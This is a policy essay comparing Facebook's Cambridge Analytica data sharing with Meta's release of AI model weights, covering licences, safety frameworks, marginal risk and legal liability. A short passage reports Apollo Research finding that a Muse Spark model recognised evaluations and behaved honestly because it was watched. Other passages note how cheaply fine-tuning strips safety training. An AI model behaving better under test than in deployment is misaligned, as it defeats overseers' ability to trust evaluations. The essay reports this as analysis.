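In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a large language model, and offered its weights to researchers only. Meta reviewed applications case by case, and approved researchers agreed to use the model for noncommercial research. About a week later, in early March, someone put the full model on BitTorrent, a system for downloading files from other users' computers. Two senators complained in a letter published by the US Senate (2023) that the leak made the model available to "anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight".

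Meta sent copyright notices to websites that hosted or linked to the leaked files, and it kept approving researchers for access. The notices could get pages removed but could not retrieve copies that people had already downloaded. In July 2023, after the leak, Meta widened access by releasing the next version, Llama 2, to anyone who accepted its licence, including nearly all businesses. Facebook, by contrast, had responded to the misuse of friends' data by giving developers less access.

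### How closely the leak matches the Kogan case

The leak is the closest parallel to Kogan's sale in Meta's dealings with model weights. In both cases, the company let outsiders take a copy under written limits, somebody passed it to people the company had not approved, and the company could not get it back. The setting was also similar, since Kogan had first built his app for academic research.

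The biggest difference is that Kogan sold his data in secret, whereas whoever leaked LLaMA gave the files away publicly from the first day. Facebook learned of Kogan's sale from a newspaper, more than a year after he began handing data over.

Meta could know about its leak within days, and it still could not recover the weights. Slowness may therefore not fully explain Facebook's loss of the data, although Facebook found out late and then waited more than two years before it tried to inspect anyone's computers. Speed would probably have helped Facebook more than it helped Meta, because Kogan had so few customers.

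The people at risk were also different. Nobody in the LLaMA case was in the position of Ben, whose likes Kogan sold without his knowledge. If the leak harmed other people, it did so later, through somebody's use of the model. The senators did ask whether Meta had trained LLaMA on posts or other data from Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp users, which would have made the two cases more alike. Meta said in its research paper on LLaMA that it had used no proprietary data.

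### The senators' letter

Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate's subcommittee on privacy and technology, wrote to Zuckerberg on 6 June 2023. Their main charge was that Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated". They said the company seemed to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk and had published little about its safety tests apart from measurements of bias. They also noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to its commercial success, which suggests that the leak may have suited the company. They reminded Zuckerberg that Meta was already under a consent decree with the Federal Trade Commission.

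The charge that the leak was foreseeable seems fair. Suppose Meta had approved 1,000 people, and each had only one chance in 1,000 of leaking the files. The chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The senators asked how many people Meta had actually approved. But however carefully Meta chose them, it would have had difficulty preventing leaks from any group large enough to be useful to science.

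The senators' evidence of misuse was weaker. They reported that ChatGPT refused to write a note from a pretend son asking for money, while LLaMA wrote it, but a fraudster could write such a note without help. They mentioned people who had used LLaMA to automate conversations on Tinder. They also wrote that pornographic deepfakes feature women "96% of the time", but the headline of the article they cite gives 96% as the share of deepfake videos that are pornographic. They said that the full scope of possible abuse "remains to be seen".

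In the fifth and most useful of their nine questions, they asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers access through an API or letting them run the model in a restricted environment hosted by Meta, and when it thought full access was necessary. Facebook faced the same choice with Kogan, who had worked from anonymised totals before he collected individual profiles. The letter also contains an example of what hosting makes possible. Stanford researchers took down Alpaca, a chatbot they had built from LLaMA, when it gave false and troubling answers, but nobody could take down LLaMA itself.

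The senators acknowledged that an API would have restricted researchers, writing that having the full model allows kinds of research and testing that closed systems make harder. They also wrote that concentrating AI in a few companies could stifle competition and entrench the largest firms. They qualified their conclusion in favour of central control with the phrase "at least at this stage of technology's development".

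Critics nevertheless called the letter a threat to open source. They had some reason to worry, although the letter proposed no ban and praised openness at length. Its questions treated the spread of the model as damage that Meta should have prevented, and both senders were working on AI legislation. Meta could easily answer the nine questions, but a university laboratory that received them might decide that publishing its next model was not worth the trouble.

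### Licences that nobody seems to enforce

From Llama 2 onwards, Meta no longer tried to choose who received the weights and relied instead on terms that every user had to accept. Under the *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), which is typical, most businesses can use, copy, distribute and modify the model for free, but those with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission. An acceptable use policy bans uses such as fraud, malware and warfare. If Meta terminates the licence because a user has broken it, the user must delete the model, just as Facebook demanded that Cambridge Analytica delete the data it had obtained.

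Like the Platform Policy, these terms let the company act only after it discovers a violation, but Facebook could at least stop giving a violator data.

The Chinese military's reported use of Llama tested the policy in late 2024. Meta called any such use unauthorised and, a few days later, announced that the US military could use its models. Transformer called both statements meaningless because Meta could not have stopped either army. That goes a little too far, since a licence can control people who want to obey it. Meta's permission matters to American defence contractors and presumably to the US government, even if it makes no difference to the Chinese military.

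Transformer found no public case of enforcement, which is good evidence that enforcement was rare, though Meta may have sent private warnings. Enforcing the acceptable use policy is also harder than sending the notices Meta sent after the leak in 2023. Those notices concerned who was offering the files, which anyone could see on a web page, whereas the policy covers what people do with the files afterwards, often on their own machines.

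Meta supplied safeguards as well as rules. But according to Transformer, the "safety layer" for Llama was an optional download, and one study put the cost of removing Llama 2's safety training at $200. Meta's own researchers found that Llama 3 complied with clearly malicious prompts up to 26% of the time, and they expected the people who deployed the model to add guardrails. That expectation is reasonable for a bank building a customer service tool, but it offers no protection against someone who downloads the model to misuse it.

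### Closed models, and then open ones again

Meta's approach to releasing model weights began to change in 2025. That July, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people, was "now in sight", and signalled that the company would be more cautious about what it published. The Decoder concluded that Meta no longer seemed to plan to release its most advanced AI the way it had released Llama.

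In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models, without releasing the weights. Meta had spent nine months rebuilding its training methods from scratch, according to Fortune (2026). The safety case for Muse Spark depended partly on Meta keeping control of the model. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) concluded that safeguards had reduced catastrophic risks to acceptable levels "for release in Meta AI", the company's own assistant. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) listed the protections as filtered training data, safety training, and guardrails in the product, with automated systems monitoring live traffic for anything the tests had missed. Only the filtering and safety training would carry over to a downloaded copy.

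Open releases resumed in August with Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights. According to NVIDIA's developer page *Muse Glimmer*, it can run on consumer hardware without network access. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta published it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. The licence allows use for any purpose, so for Glimmer Meta gave up even the written limits it had placed on Llama.

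Meta was more hesitant about its larger models. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta would not say whether it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3 when the model came out in September. In October, Meta announced a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. A few days later, on 15 October, it published the weights of Muse Spark Open. *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (PyTorch, 2026) identifies this model as version 1.2, which is older than the version released in September.

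Meta now publishes a model that is at least one step behind its best. Alexandr Wang, who leads its AI work, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, citing security and performance. This resembles the staged release of GLM-5.3, because Meta first offered version 1.2 as a hosted model and could see what customers did with it.

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) advertises it as the first model of its class to run on a desktop, using two linked Apple computers. The computers are expensive, but they fit in a bedroom, and no cloud company can cut off the user. Lambert's *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026) ranks the model near DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, all of which people could already download. Someone looking for the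 most capable open model to misuse would probably have chosen one of those, so this release added less risk than the model's size suggests.

The release came with additional safety training. In a passage Lambert quotes from the model card, the document developers publish to describe a model, Meta says this training should make the model more robust against misuse when it runs "without system guardrails". Meta also recommends that users add their own guardrails, as it did with Llama 3. But it provided tools for fine-tuning the model, and a little fine-tuning is enough to undo safety training. Most people want those tools for ordinary reasons, such as teaching the model a company's programming style. Meta can't give them the tools while withholding the tools from someone who wants to remove the refusals.

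The Muse licence is stricter than Llama's. Lambert says companies above a revenue limit need a separate agreement, products must display "Built with Muse", and users must accept an acceptable-use policy. The terms also cover the model's outputs and anything derived from the model, much as Facebook's rules covered data derived from profiles. Lambert expects many users to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only egregious violations. He says almost nobody complied when Meta and Moonshot asked for similar labels on products built with their models.

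Unsloth, a separate company, published an early compressed copy of the model on Hugging Face as *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*. The page is labelled with the Muse licence and gives a short command that downloads and runs the model.

Meta also seems to have changed its mind about who should use its models. In 2024 it was defending itself over their military use in China. Wang now expects Chinese developers to adopt Muse Spark Open, and Kitson reports that he thinks it would be good if foreign users took up the principles built into the model. The two positions are consistent, since Wang was talking about developers, but Meta cannot tell whether a developer or an army is downloading the model.

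### Zuckerberg's case for openness

Zuckerberg gave his reasons for resuming open releases on 10 August 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that safety comes from a balance of power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person could win in court even when they were in the wrong, but if everybody had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. He likewise argues that a single owner of superhuman hacking ability could break into almost anything, but that if everyone had it, defenders would use it to repair their systems. He points out that companies had recently relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities during security incidents, including one at Hugging Face.

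Most of this is an argument for giving many people access to AI, which a free hosted service would also do. Zuckerberg promises such a service, funded partly by customers who pay for more computing power. The argument is a reason to publish weights in particular only if one distrusts the hosts, who could change the model, raise the price or shut people out. That is a serious worry about any company, including Meta, though Zuckerberg presents Meta as the company whose lead in AI would favour individuals.

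The comparison with lawyers is also weaker than it looks, because both sides in court argue the same case in front of a judge, whereas an attacker can choose the one hospital that hasn't installed its updates. That hospital is still exposed even if the same model could have found the flaw for it. Zuckerberg answers that defenders will have more computing power and sometimes better models. This may be right for governments and large companies. He also proposes that AI companies give the government early versions of new models so that it can protect critical systems first.

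He is less sure about biology. He observes that criminals have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, and says that "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge" then "we should adjust our strategy". In the meantime, he wants governments to control physical materials, which would help against misuse of any model, open or closed.

Waiting for examples of harm can be a sensible policy for a hosted model, because the company can change the model when one appears, but after publishing weights it can change only what it publishes next. Zuckerberg took a similar approach to leaks by Facebook's developers in his 2012 email to Lessin. He now shows more humility about what he does not know, and his company tests for biological risks before it releases a model. But he would still be relying on evidence of harm to decide when to stop, and in 2012 the platform was already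 giving away the kind of data that Kogan later sold.

Zuckerberg also writes that the most dangerous outcome would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Keeping Muse Wonder's weights private does not strictly contradict this, because a company can keep the weights and still sell access to the model. But it suggests that Meta accepts one of its critics' arguments, that some models are currently too capable for their weights to be published.

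### What Meta checks now

Facebook checked little more than a link before giving an app like Kogan's access to friends' data. Meta has a written procedure, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, for assessing what a dishonest user could do with its AI models. The second version, published in April 2026, applies to both open and closed models.

Under the framework, experts first describe disasters that a model might help cause through hacking, chemical or biological weapons, or people losing control of AI. Staff then test the model without its safeguards. If Meta is considering publishing the weights, they also train the model further in the dangerous subject to estimate the most an outsider could get out of it. OpenAI ran this kind of test on gpt-oss. Two senior managers then rate the risk as critical, high, or "moderate or lower". Meta may release a model rated high or critical only if safeguards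 reduce the risk to "moderate or lower".

In the hacking tests, for example, the first stage consists of simple puzzles, such as breaking into one poorly defended machine, and the model gets ten attempts at each. If it solves fewer than 75% of them in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower and needs no further hacking tests of this kind. Allowing ten attempts makes this a cautious filter, because a model with only about a 13% chance of success on each attempt has about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in ten (1 − 0.87^10 ≈ 0.75).

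A model that does better moves to a second stage, where it has to try realistic attacks, and Meta provisionally treats it as high risk until it has finished. Breaking into one simulated company network without setting off an alarm, at least once in ten attempts, can be enough to confirm the rating. Muse Spark Open is capable enough that it probably reached the second stage, so outsiders would most like to see its results there.

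Another strength of the framework is that Meta compares what a model makes possible with what would be possible without any general-purpose AI. If it compared a new model only with those already available, every release would make the next one look safer. Under its own rule, Meta cannot defend a dangerous release by pointing out that Kimi K3 is already public.

Its weakest point for open models is the role of safeguards. Meta's example of an acceptable result is a model that refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time on a test about biological weapons, and at least 40% of the time when the questioner uses known tricks. At 40%, someone who makes three independent attempts has a 94% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer (1 − 0.4³). A company that hosts the model might notice the attempts and close the account, but a person with the weights can keep trying in private. Meta says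 it also considers attackers who retrain an open model, and that it may require more where the risk is greater, but its example sets no passing mark for a model that has been retrained.

If Meta takes those attackers seriously, it can safely publish only models that would be rated moderate or lower without any safeguards. It has said that Muse Spark Open "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". This could mean that the model met that standard, or that it was rated higher and the extra safety training brought the rating down, which would be a much weaker reason to publish. The announcement also uses a newer name for the framework, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, so the thresholds may have changed since April.

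The three cases differ in what the company examined before it handed over a copy:

| | Kogan's app, 2013 | LLaMA, February 2023 | Muse Spark Open, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could get a copy | Any registered developer whose users agreed | Researchers Meta approved | Anyone |
| Check on the recipient | A working link to a privacy policy | An application | Acceptance of a licence |
| Published tests of what could go wrong | None | Mainly measurements of bias | Tests for catastrophic misuse |
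| Written limits | Platform Policy | Noncommercial research only | Muse licence and use policy |

Meta vetted the people who received LLaMA but did little to test the model, whereas for Muse Spark Open it tested the model and did little to vet recipients. The newer approach makes more sense for weights that anyone can pass on, because the test results still apply whoever ends up with the model, while vetting a researcher doesn't control who has the model once that researcher's copy is on BitTorrent.

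However, the tests would not have caught something like the Cambridge Analytica affair. The framework covers only catastrophic outcomes that are immediate or impossible to remedy. Large-scale fraud can qualify, but a consultancy's use of an open model to profile 30 million voters probably would not. Meta says it deals with lesser harms through other processes, which for its hosted models include monitoring their use.

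In the August essay, Zuckerberg writes that nobody, including himself, should be the only person deciding how to release superintelligence. He says Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria and to review whether each release meets them. This is better than leaving the decision to Zuckerberg alone, though the directors know that he controls the company.

Outsiders have had less evidence to work with. The comparisons that Lambert cites measure Muse Spark Open's capabilities and provide little information about its safety. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, examined a near-final version of the original, closed Muse Spark. It found that the model recognised when it was being tested more often than any other model it had observed, and sometimes reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being tested. Such a model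 may behave better in a test than it does afterwards, which Meta's framework lists as a danger in its own right.

When Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October, it put detailed results in the model card and promised a full evaluation report "soon". The framework allows this, since it asks for a report "in a timely manner" and for a prompt update when a closed model becomes open. The delay would matter little for a hosted model, because Meta could still act on any mistake a reader found in the report. Because these weights are already public, such a finding can influence only Meta's next release.

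## How much harm followed from each kind of openness

Accounts of the Cambridge Analytica affair often treat two harms as one. Nobody seriously disputes that about 30 million people in the US lost control of personal data. Many people also believe that Cambridge Analytica used the data to change votes in the US and perhaps in Britain, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Because the alleged effect on votes is what made the affair frightening, the strength of that evidence affects how strong a warning the affair is about releasing model weights.

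### The loss of control

By 2015 Ben's Facebook likes could be in a political database he had never heard of. The ICO criticised how people had stored their copies of the data, with "little thought for effective security measures". It described no resulting fraud or blackmail in its letter, so most of the 30 million people may have suffered no harm they could identify.

The loss still isn't trivial, because selling people's data without asking can wrong them even if nothing else happens to them. Even Kogan, in his statement to a US Senate subcommittee (*Testimony of Dr. Aleksandr Kogan*, 2018), called people's anger about this "understandable" and regretted not anticipating it.

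### How well likes reveal personality

For Kogan's scores to change votes, likes have to reveal personality, and ads matched to personality have to persuade people.

Researchers measure a prediction's accuracy by its correlation with the true value, which is 0 for a useless prediction and 1 for a perfect one. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a pooled analysis of earlier studies, in which the correlation between people's traces on social media and their personality ranged from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. In an email quoted by The Outline, Kogan put the correlation between his predicted scores and people's actual scores at about 0.3 for all five traits, which is at the low end of that range.

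The Outline translated this correlation of 0.3 as "30 percent", which is misleading. The scores captured only 9% of the differences between people, which is the square of the correlation. But if both sets of scores follow a bell curve, Kogan could predict whether Ben was more extraverted than average and be right about 60% of the time (½ + arcsin(0.3)/π), compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Kogan preferred a figure that sounds worse. He told senators that the predictions were right on all five traits for 1% of users and wrong on all five for about 6%, according to Courthouse News' *Cambridge Analytica Quiz Designer Apologizes For Data Mining Role*. A correlation of 0.3 gives roughly these numbers if one sorts each trait into low, medium and high, so he may have counted that way. The scores were poor but better than random guesses among three bands, which would get all five traits right 0.4%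 of the time and all five wrong 13% of the time.

That may be good enough for advertising, because a campaign doesn't need to be right about Ben if it can find a group that is, on average, a little more anxious or sociable than everyone else. Kogan, who had an obvious interest in playing down the value of the data he sold, accepted that it was useful for understanding large groups but called it "entirely ineffective for microtargeting".

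The likes may keep this modest value for years. *Examining the Postdictive Validity of Self-Report Big Five Personality Traits* compared ten years of page likes with people's current personality scores. The links were generally small, but even the older likes still had some predictive power.

### Whether matched ads work

The best-known evidence that they do is *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz and colleagues, 2017). The team included Kosinski and Stillwell, the psychologists who had once negotiated with Cambridge Analytica. For a beauty retailer, they chose ten likes typical of extraverts, such as "Making People Laugh", and ten typical of introverts, such as "Stargate". They then showed women in each group an ad written for extraverts or one written for introverts. A second campaign did the same with the personality trait of openness. In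 a third, they compared a game company's usual ad with a calmer one for an audience they had found to be introverted.

| Product | Trait | People reached | Effect of matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer | Extraversion | 3,129,993 | 1.54 times as many purchases |
| Crossword app | Openness | 84,176 | 1.31 times as many installs |
| Puzzle game | Introversion | 534,250 | 1.15 times as many installs |

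The beauty retailer's increase in purchases looks large because so few women bought anything. About 15 of every 100,000 women who saw a matching ad made a purchase, compared with about 10 of every 100,000 who saw a mismatched one. Matching made no difference to how many clicked. In the crossword campaign, only people low in openness responded significantly better to the matching ad. However, Matz and colleagues call their estimates conservative because they judged each person by a single like, whereas Kogan often had many.

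*Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity* (Eckles, Gordon and Johnson, 2018) objects that other differences between the groups could explain the results. For instance, Facebook's software chooses who in an audience sees an ad, and may have shown the matching ads to people who were more likely to buy anyway. The objection is serious because a few keen shoppers could account for a gap of five purchases in 100,000.

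The campaigns also ran on Facebook's ordinary advertising tools, which let any advertiser choose an audience by its likes. The researchers used the myPersonality data to learn which likes to choose, but they didn't need a file of 30 million named voters. Kogan similarly told the Senate subcommittee that Cambridge Analytica could already target people through Facebook with little need for his work. Whatever his motives, he may be right.

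Political persuasion is harder than selling cosmetics. Hersh (2018), a political scientist at Tufts University, gives several reasons in *Written Testimony of Eitan Hersh*. Persuasion fades quickly, and the secret ballot prevents a campaign from learning whose mind it changed. In experiments he ran with a colleague, voters penalised candidates for ads meant for somebody else, often enough to cancel the gains from well-aimed ones. Campaigns' predictions of which voters are black or Hispanic are wrong 25–30% of the time, and he expects predictions of personality to be much worse.

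He thinks Facebook data could be more useful for getting supporters to vote. In states that don't record voters' party, a campaign could use the data to find its supporters. This use is more ordinary than the manipulation people feared, and it doesn't require personality scores.

Ben Tappin and colleagues tested how much a political campaign needs to know about voters to target its ads. In 2022 they showed video ads about two policies to more than 23,000 people, then used the results to choose ads for over 5,000 others. According to MIT News, choosing ads by one characteristic, such as party, could make them 70% more persuasive than showing everyone the single best ad. Using two to four characteristics added no further benefit. The advantage of targeting varied between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment.

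Some evidence points the other way. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* describes four British studies, with between 440 and 804 participants each, in which people rated ten political ads designed to look like Facebook ads. They found ads that matched their personality more persuasive. A follow-up, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that telling people about the targeting did not remove the effect. But someone can rate an ad as persuasive and still vote as before. The British researchers defend using such ratings by citing a correlation of 0.41 between them and people's attitudes or intentions.

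The largest experiment measured the combined effect of all the political ads a person sees. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues) studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. For six weeks, the researchers removed all political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen participants. This had no detectable effect on turnout, opinions of Donald Trump or how people voted. Some Facebook users lost only the ads that campaigns had targeted using their own data about people, which are the closest to what Cambridge Analytica sold. No effect of removing these ads remained significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. Meta collaborated on the study but could not block publication.

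The experiment covered only the last weeks of a polarised election, when few people were undecided, and most presidential ads went to a party's own supporters. Its results also allow for a gain of up to 30 net votes per $1,000 spent. At that rate, $1 million would gain 30,000 votes, enough to decide a close state. The true figure is probably far lower. Aggarwal et al. (2023), who ran a field experiment on digital advertising, also expect even large campaigns to have "modest" effects on turnout.

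Kogan's personality scores are therefore unlikely to have swung the 2016 election, but nobody can rule out a small effect. Hersh was also sceptical, with "a high degree of uncertainty". Kogan told the senators there was "almost no chance" that the data could have helped a campaign, but the evidence doesn't justify that much confidence.

### What the UK regulator concluded

The ICO examined Cambridge Analytica's own files and found little special about the company's methods. Staff mostly used free, well-known software. They tried various standard models and kept whichever predicted best, as data scientists commonly do. The company advertised "over 5,000 data points" on each of 230 million American adults. The ICO thought this may have been an exaggeration. In September 2015, for example, the company seems to have had about 500 items of bought consumer data on each of 160 million people, and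 570 data points on Facebook likes for each of 30 million.

The ICO suspected that campaigns had used some of Kogan's data in the 2016 presidential election, but it could not tell from the files whether any particular part of a campaign had done so.

The ICO was more definite about Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. It found no involvement by Cambridge Analytica beyond early enquiries about UKIP's data (UKIP was a party that wanted to leave). Facebook estimated that Kogan's app had collected data on at least 1 million people in the UK, but the data he passed on concerned US voters. The ICO also found signs of a 2014 plan to target UK voters in the same way, which apparently went no further.

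Byline Times (2020) complained that newspapers had misreported this as clearing the Leave campaigns of all wrongdoing. It pointed out that the ICO had published a letter answering a committee's questions rather than a full report, and that informed critics had never alleged the connection the ICO ruled out. The complaint is fair, since Vote Leave and Leave.EU had both paid fines for other breaches of the law. But it does not weaken the finding about Kogan's data, because a file of American voters is of little use in a British referendum.

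### What an open model adds

To judge the harm from Kogan's data or from published weights, it helps to ask what people could do with them that they could not do before. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* breaks this question about marginal risk into steps. An analyst first describes the threat, including who would carry it out and how. She then establishes how much of the harm already happens and what defences exist, before asking what the open model adds. Finally, she considers how easily defenders could adapt and states her assumptions.

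The paper uses fake nude pictures of real people as an example. The person making them often knows the victim. People could make them before open image models existed, first with Photoshop and later with face-swapping tools, and one bot on the messaging service Telegram produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. There were also some defences. Social media companies could remove the pictures, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinated takedowns across platforms.

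Open models made the abuse easier. Once someone fine-tunes an image model to depict a particular person and shares it, others can make pictures of her without any skill. A company that hosts an image generator can block such requests, but users can easily get around the guardrails on an open model. Many of these models run on a phone or a laptop, so stopping their spread is no longer realistic. The authorities can still go after the pictures and the models fine-tuned to depict particular people.

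The paper concluded in February 2024 that the marginal risk was considerable, citing several real incidents. Some of its contributors worked at Meta and Hugging Face, which had an interest in open models, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the risk.

Of all the harms from open weights, fake nude pictures are the most like what happened to Ben. The victim may never have used an AI model, and someone she trusted with her photographs may have supplied them. The injury is usually much worse, though. A fake nude picture sent around Ben's school would have hurt him far more than a stranger's guess at his extraversion.

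Most claims about misuse had weaker support. The paper examined seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse and found that six had left out part of the analysis. Those six could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk, though the omissions did not make them wrong.

### Hacking with open models

The paper's reassuring assessment of hacking risk is now out of date. In early 2024, it rated the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws as low. It reported no known evidence that malicious users had succeeded in this with open models, and it predicted that defenders would keep better tools than attackers.

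On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, concerns software that uses AI to carry out attacks with little human help. Security professionals originally built such programs to test their clients' defences. The NCSC said attacks had become cheaper because attackers could combine the software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It said the program receiving the most attention was Artex, which was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission.

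This is good evidence that open models now contribute to real attacks, but it doesn't show how much, because "or" joins two sources of AI, open models and resellers. Resellers give criminals access to a hosted model without the host's permission. If every open model vanished, some attackers would presumably buy resold access instead, so the marginal harm from open weights is only the harm that would stop. Resold access is better for defenders in one respect, because a host that discovers the account can close it.

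Comparing incident counts for hosted and open-weight models would probably be misleading. A company that hosts a model can search its records for misuse and publish what it finds, but nobody keeps such records for a model running on a criminal's own computer. Hosted models could therefore appear in more reports even if they aren't misused more often.

The NCSC also said that the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness, and that their tools did not let them do anything a typical attacker couldn't. But the attacks were faster, larger in scale and more persistent, which can still do a lot of harm. For example, an organisation that takes two weeks to install a fix will be in time to stop an attacker who needs a month, but not one who needs a day.

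### Biological weapons

The evidence of harm from open model weights is thin, and much of it is old. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* reports that one group of researchers showed that open models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. Others replied that the same information was on the internet. Two studies published in 2024 found that language models did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for an attack, compared with the internet alone. The paper adds that information may not be the main obstacle, because someone who has it must still carry out the later steps of an attack.

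These studies tested models far weaker than those people can download now. They also measured access to information, which is only part of what a would-be attacker needs. A modern model might help more by explaining why an experiment failed than by supplying textbook facts.

Newer evidence comes mostly from developers' tests, such as OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible, which suggested that it was at most slightly more dangerous than other open models. Such tests can compare models fairly well, but they can't establish how many people would try to build a weapon with one or how many would succeed. Researchers can't run that experiment, and the absence of a known attack shows only that such attacks have so far been rare or unsuccessful. That isn't evidence of safety, and high scores on biology questions don't prove that a novice could make a weapon.

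### Other suppliers

If Facebook had refused to give out friends' likes, Kogan could not have bought the same data from a rival. Thousands of developers held copies of such data, but all of them had got it from Facebook, so Facebook could have stopped the whole supply by itself.

No developer has that power over open models, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI publish capable weights in China, and OpenAI and Meta do so in the US. On Moonshot's hacking test, Kimi K3.1 Pro offered attackers much more than its predecessor did, but nothing beyond DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored slightly higher. Most of the apparent danger disappears in the comparison with V4.1-Flash, though an attacker who had both models might do slightly better than with either alone, since they may fail at different tasks.

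A calculation shows when this reasoning works. Suppose five developers have models with the same dangerous ability, and each independently has a 50% chance of publishing its model this year. The chance that at least one does is 97%. If one of them decides to hold back, that chance falls only to 94%. But if only one developer has such a model, its decision to hold back lowers the chance from 50% to zero.

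The argument that people could get something similar elsewhere therefore fails for a model well ahead of the rest. For a while its developer, like Facebook, is the only source of what it offers. Rivals may catch up within months, but that delay is valuable if defenders use it to repair software before attackers have the same tool.

Even for an ordinary release, the argument assumes that other developers would have published the same models anyway, which may not be true. A company may publish a model because its competitor did, or train its next model on a competitor's open one, as Thinking Machines did with Kimi K2.5. Part of the risk from the later release should then be attributed to the earlier one, which made it more likely or better. Five developers could also each say truthfully that their own release added little because the other four had published. Only a limit that applied to all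 of them would change the outcome, and an American rule alone would not be enough because so many of the leading open models come from China.

### How bad the worst case could be

The Facebook data could do only limited damage. In the worst plausible case, every record leaks, fraudsters use the birthdays for years, and the personality scores help tip a close election. That would be serious, but the files contain only facts and guesses about particular people and can't perform tasks. A sufficiently capable model might help someone shut down a hospital's computers or make a pathogen spread more easily, which the Facebook data could not do.

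This difference grows as models improve, which can happen quickly. In December 2026, shortly after reporting that attackers had gained no new abilities, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. In the summary, it warns that progress in leading models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". If open models reach the same level within a year, nobody will be able to withdraw that ability from the people who have downloaded them.

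The harms are also distributed differently. Once Kogan sold the data, millions of people were certain to be harmed, most of them only slightly. Most releases of model weights probably do limited harm, but a rare one might do an enormous amount. A release with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a million deaths has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths, even though such releases would almost always pass without a disaster.

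A record of releases without catastrophe therefore offers limited reassurance. If every release carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, there would still be a 61% chance of getting through 50 releases without one (0.99^50 ≈ 0.61). The earlier releases were also of weaker models, so they are a poor guide to the risk of the next one.

This reasoning depends on a probability that nobody knows, so anyone can justify banning almost anything by imagining a large enough disaster and giving it a small chance. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* does not solve this problem, since it leaves out unforeseen risks and scenarios in which AI systems take control. It also has no method for weighing a model's risks against its benefits.

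A release should still be judged only by its marginal risk, meaning the chance of disaster it adds. That may be close to zero for a model no better than the ones already on Hugging Face, but it could be most of the total risk for the first open model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

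## Who answers in law for what recipients do

In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook but not Kogan, who had sold the data. Kogan's settlement required him to delete the data. Facebook's settlement, reached the same month, required it to pay $5 billion, or about 33 days of revenue at the 2018 rate given by the FTC.

Regulators sued Facebook over its own conduct, mainly what it had told users and how little it supervised the apps, rather than over Kogan's sale itself. A developer who publishes model weights may have told the eventual victims nothing and may have no way to supervise anyone.

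### The order of 2012

The FTC can sue a company that deceives consumers, but it usually can't fine one for a first offence. It can seek a fine when a company breaks an earlier order, and Facebook had been under one since 2012. The Congressional Research Service's *Facebook's $5 Billion Privacy Settlement with the Federal Trade Commission* explains that the case behind the order was largely about apps, because Facebook's default settings let developers collect information about a user's friends. Facebook settled, and according to infoDOCKET's *FTC Imposes $5 Billion Penalty and New Privacy Restrictions on Facebook* (2019), a repost of the FTC's announcement, the order banned it from misrepresenting how far it shared personal information with outsiders and required a reasonable privacy program.

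Facebook kept friend permissions anyway. In 2019 the Department of Justice called this "the very same conduct" that had led to the order. This charge was that Facebook had misled people like Ben about who could get their data, so it would have stood even if Kogan had never sold anything.

Kogan's sale is more relevant to the charge that Facebook lacked a reasonable privacy program. That charge rested on the lack of vetting and enforcement that favoured profitable developers, according to Mondaq's *FTC Unfriends Facebook*, a law firm's summary.

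The settlement required Facebook to cut off any developers who did not certify compliance with its policies or could not justify their need for particular data. A new committee of independent directors would oversee privacy, and Zuckerberg had to certify every quarter that the company was complying. Two of the FTC's five commissioners voted against the deal because they thought it was too lenient.

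Certifications from developers are weak evidence, as Facebook had already found with Cambridge Analytica. Asking developers to justify their requests is more useful, because it happens before they get the data. In May 2023 the FTC alleged that some developers still had access to private data as recently as mid-2020, and that an independent assessor had found "gaps and weaknesses" in the new privacy program (Appel 2023).

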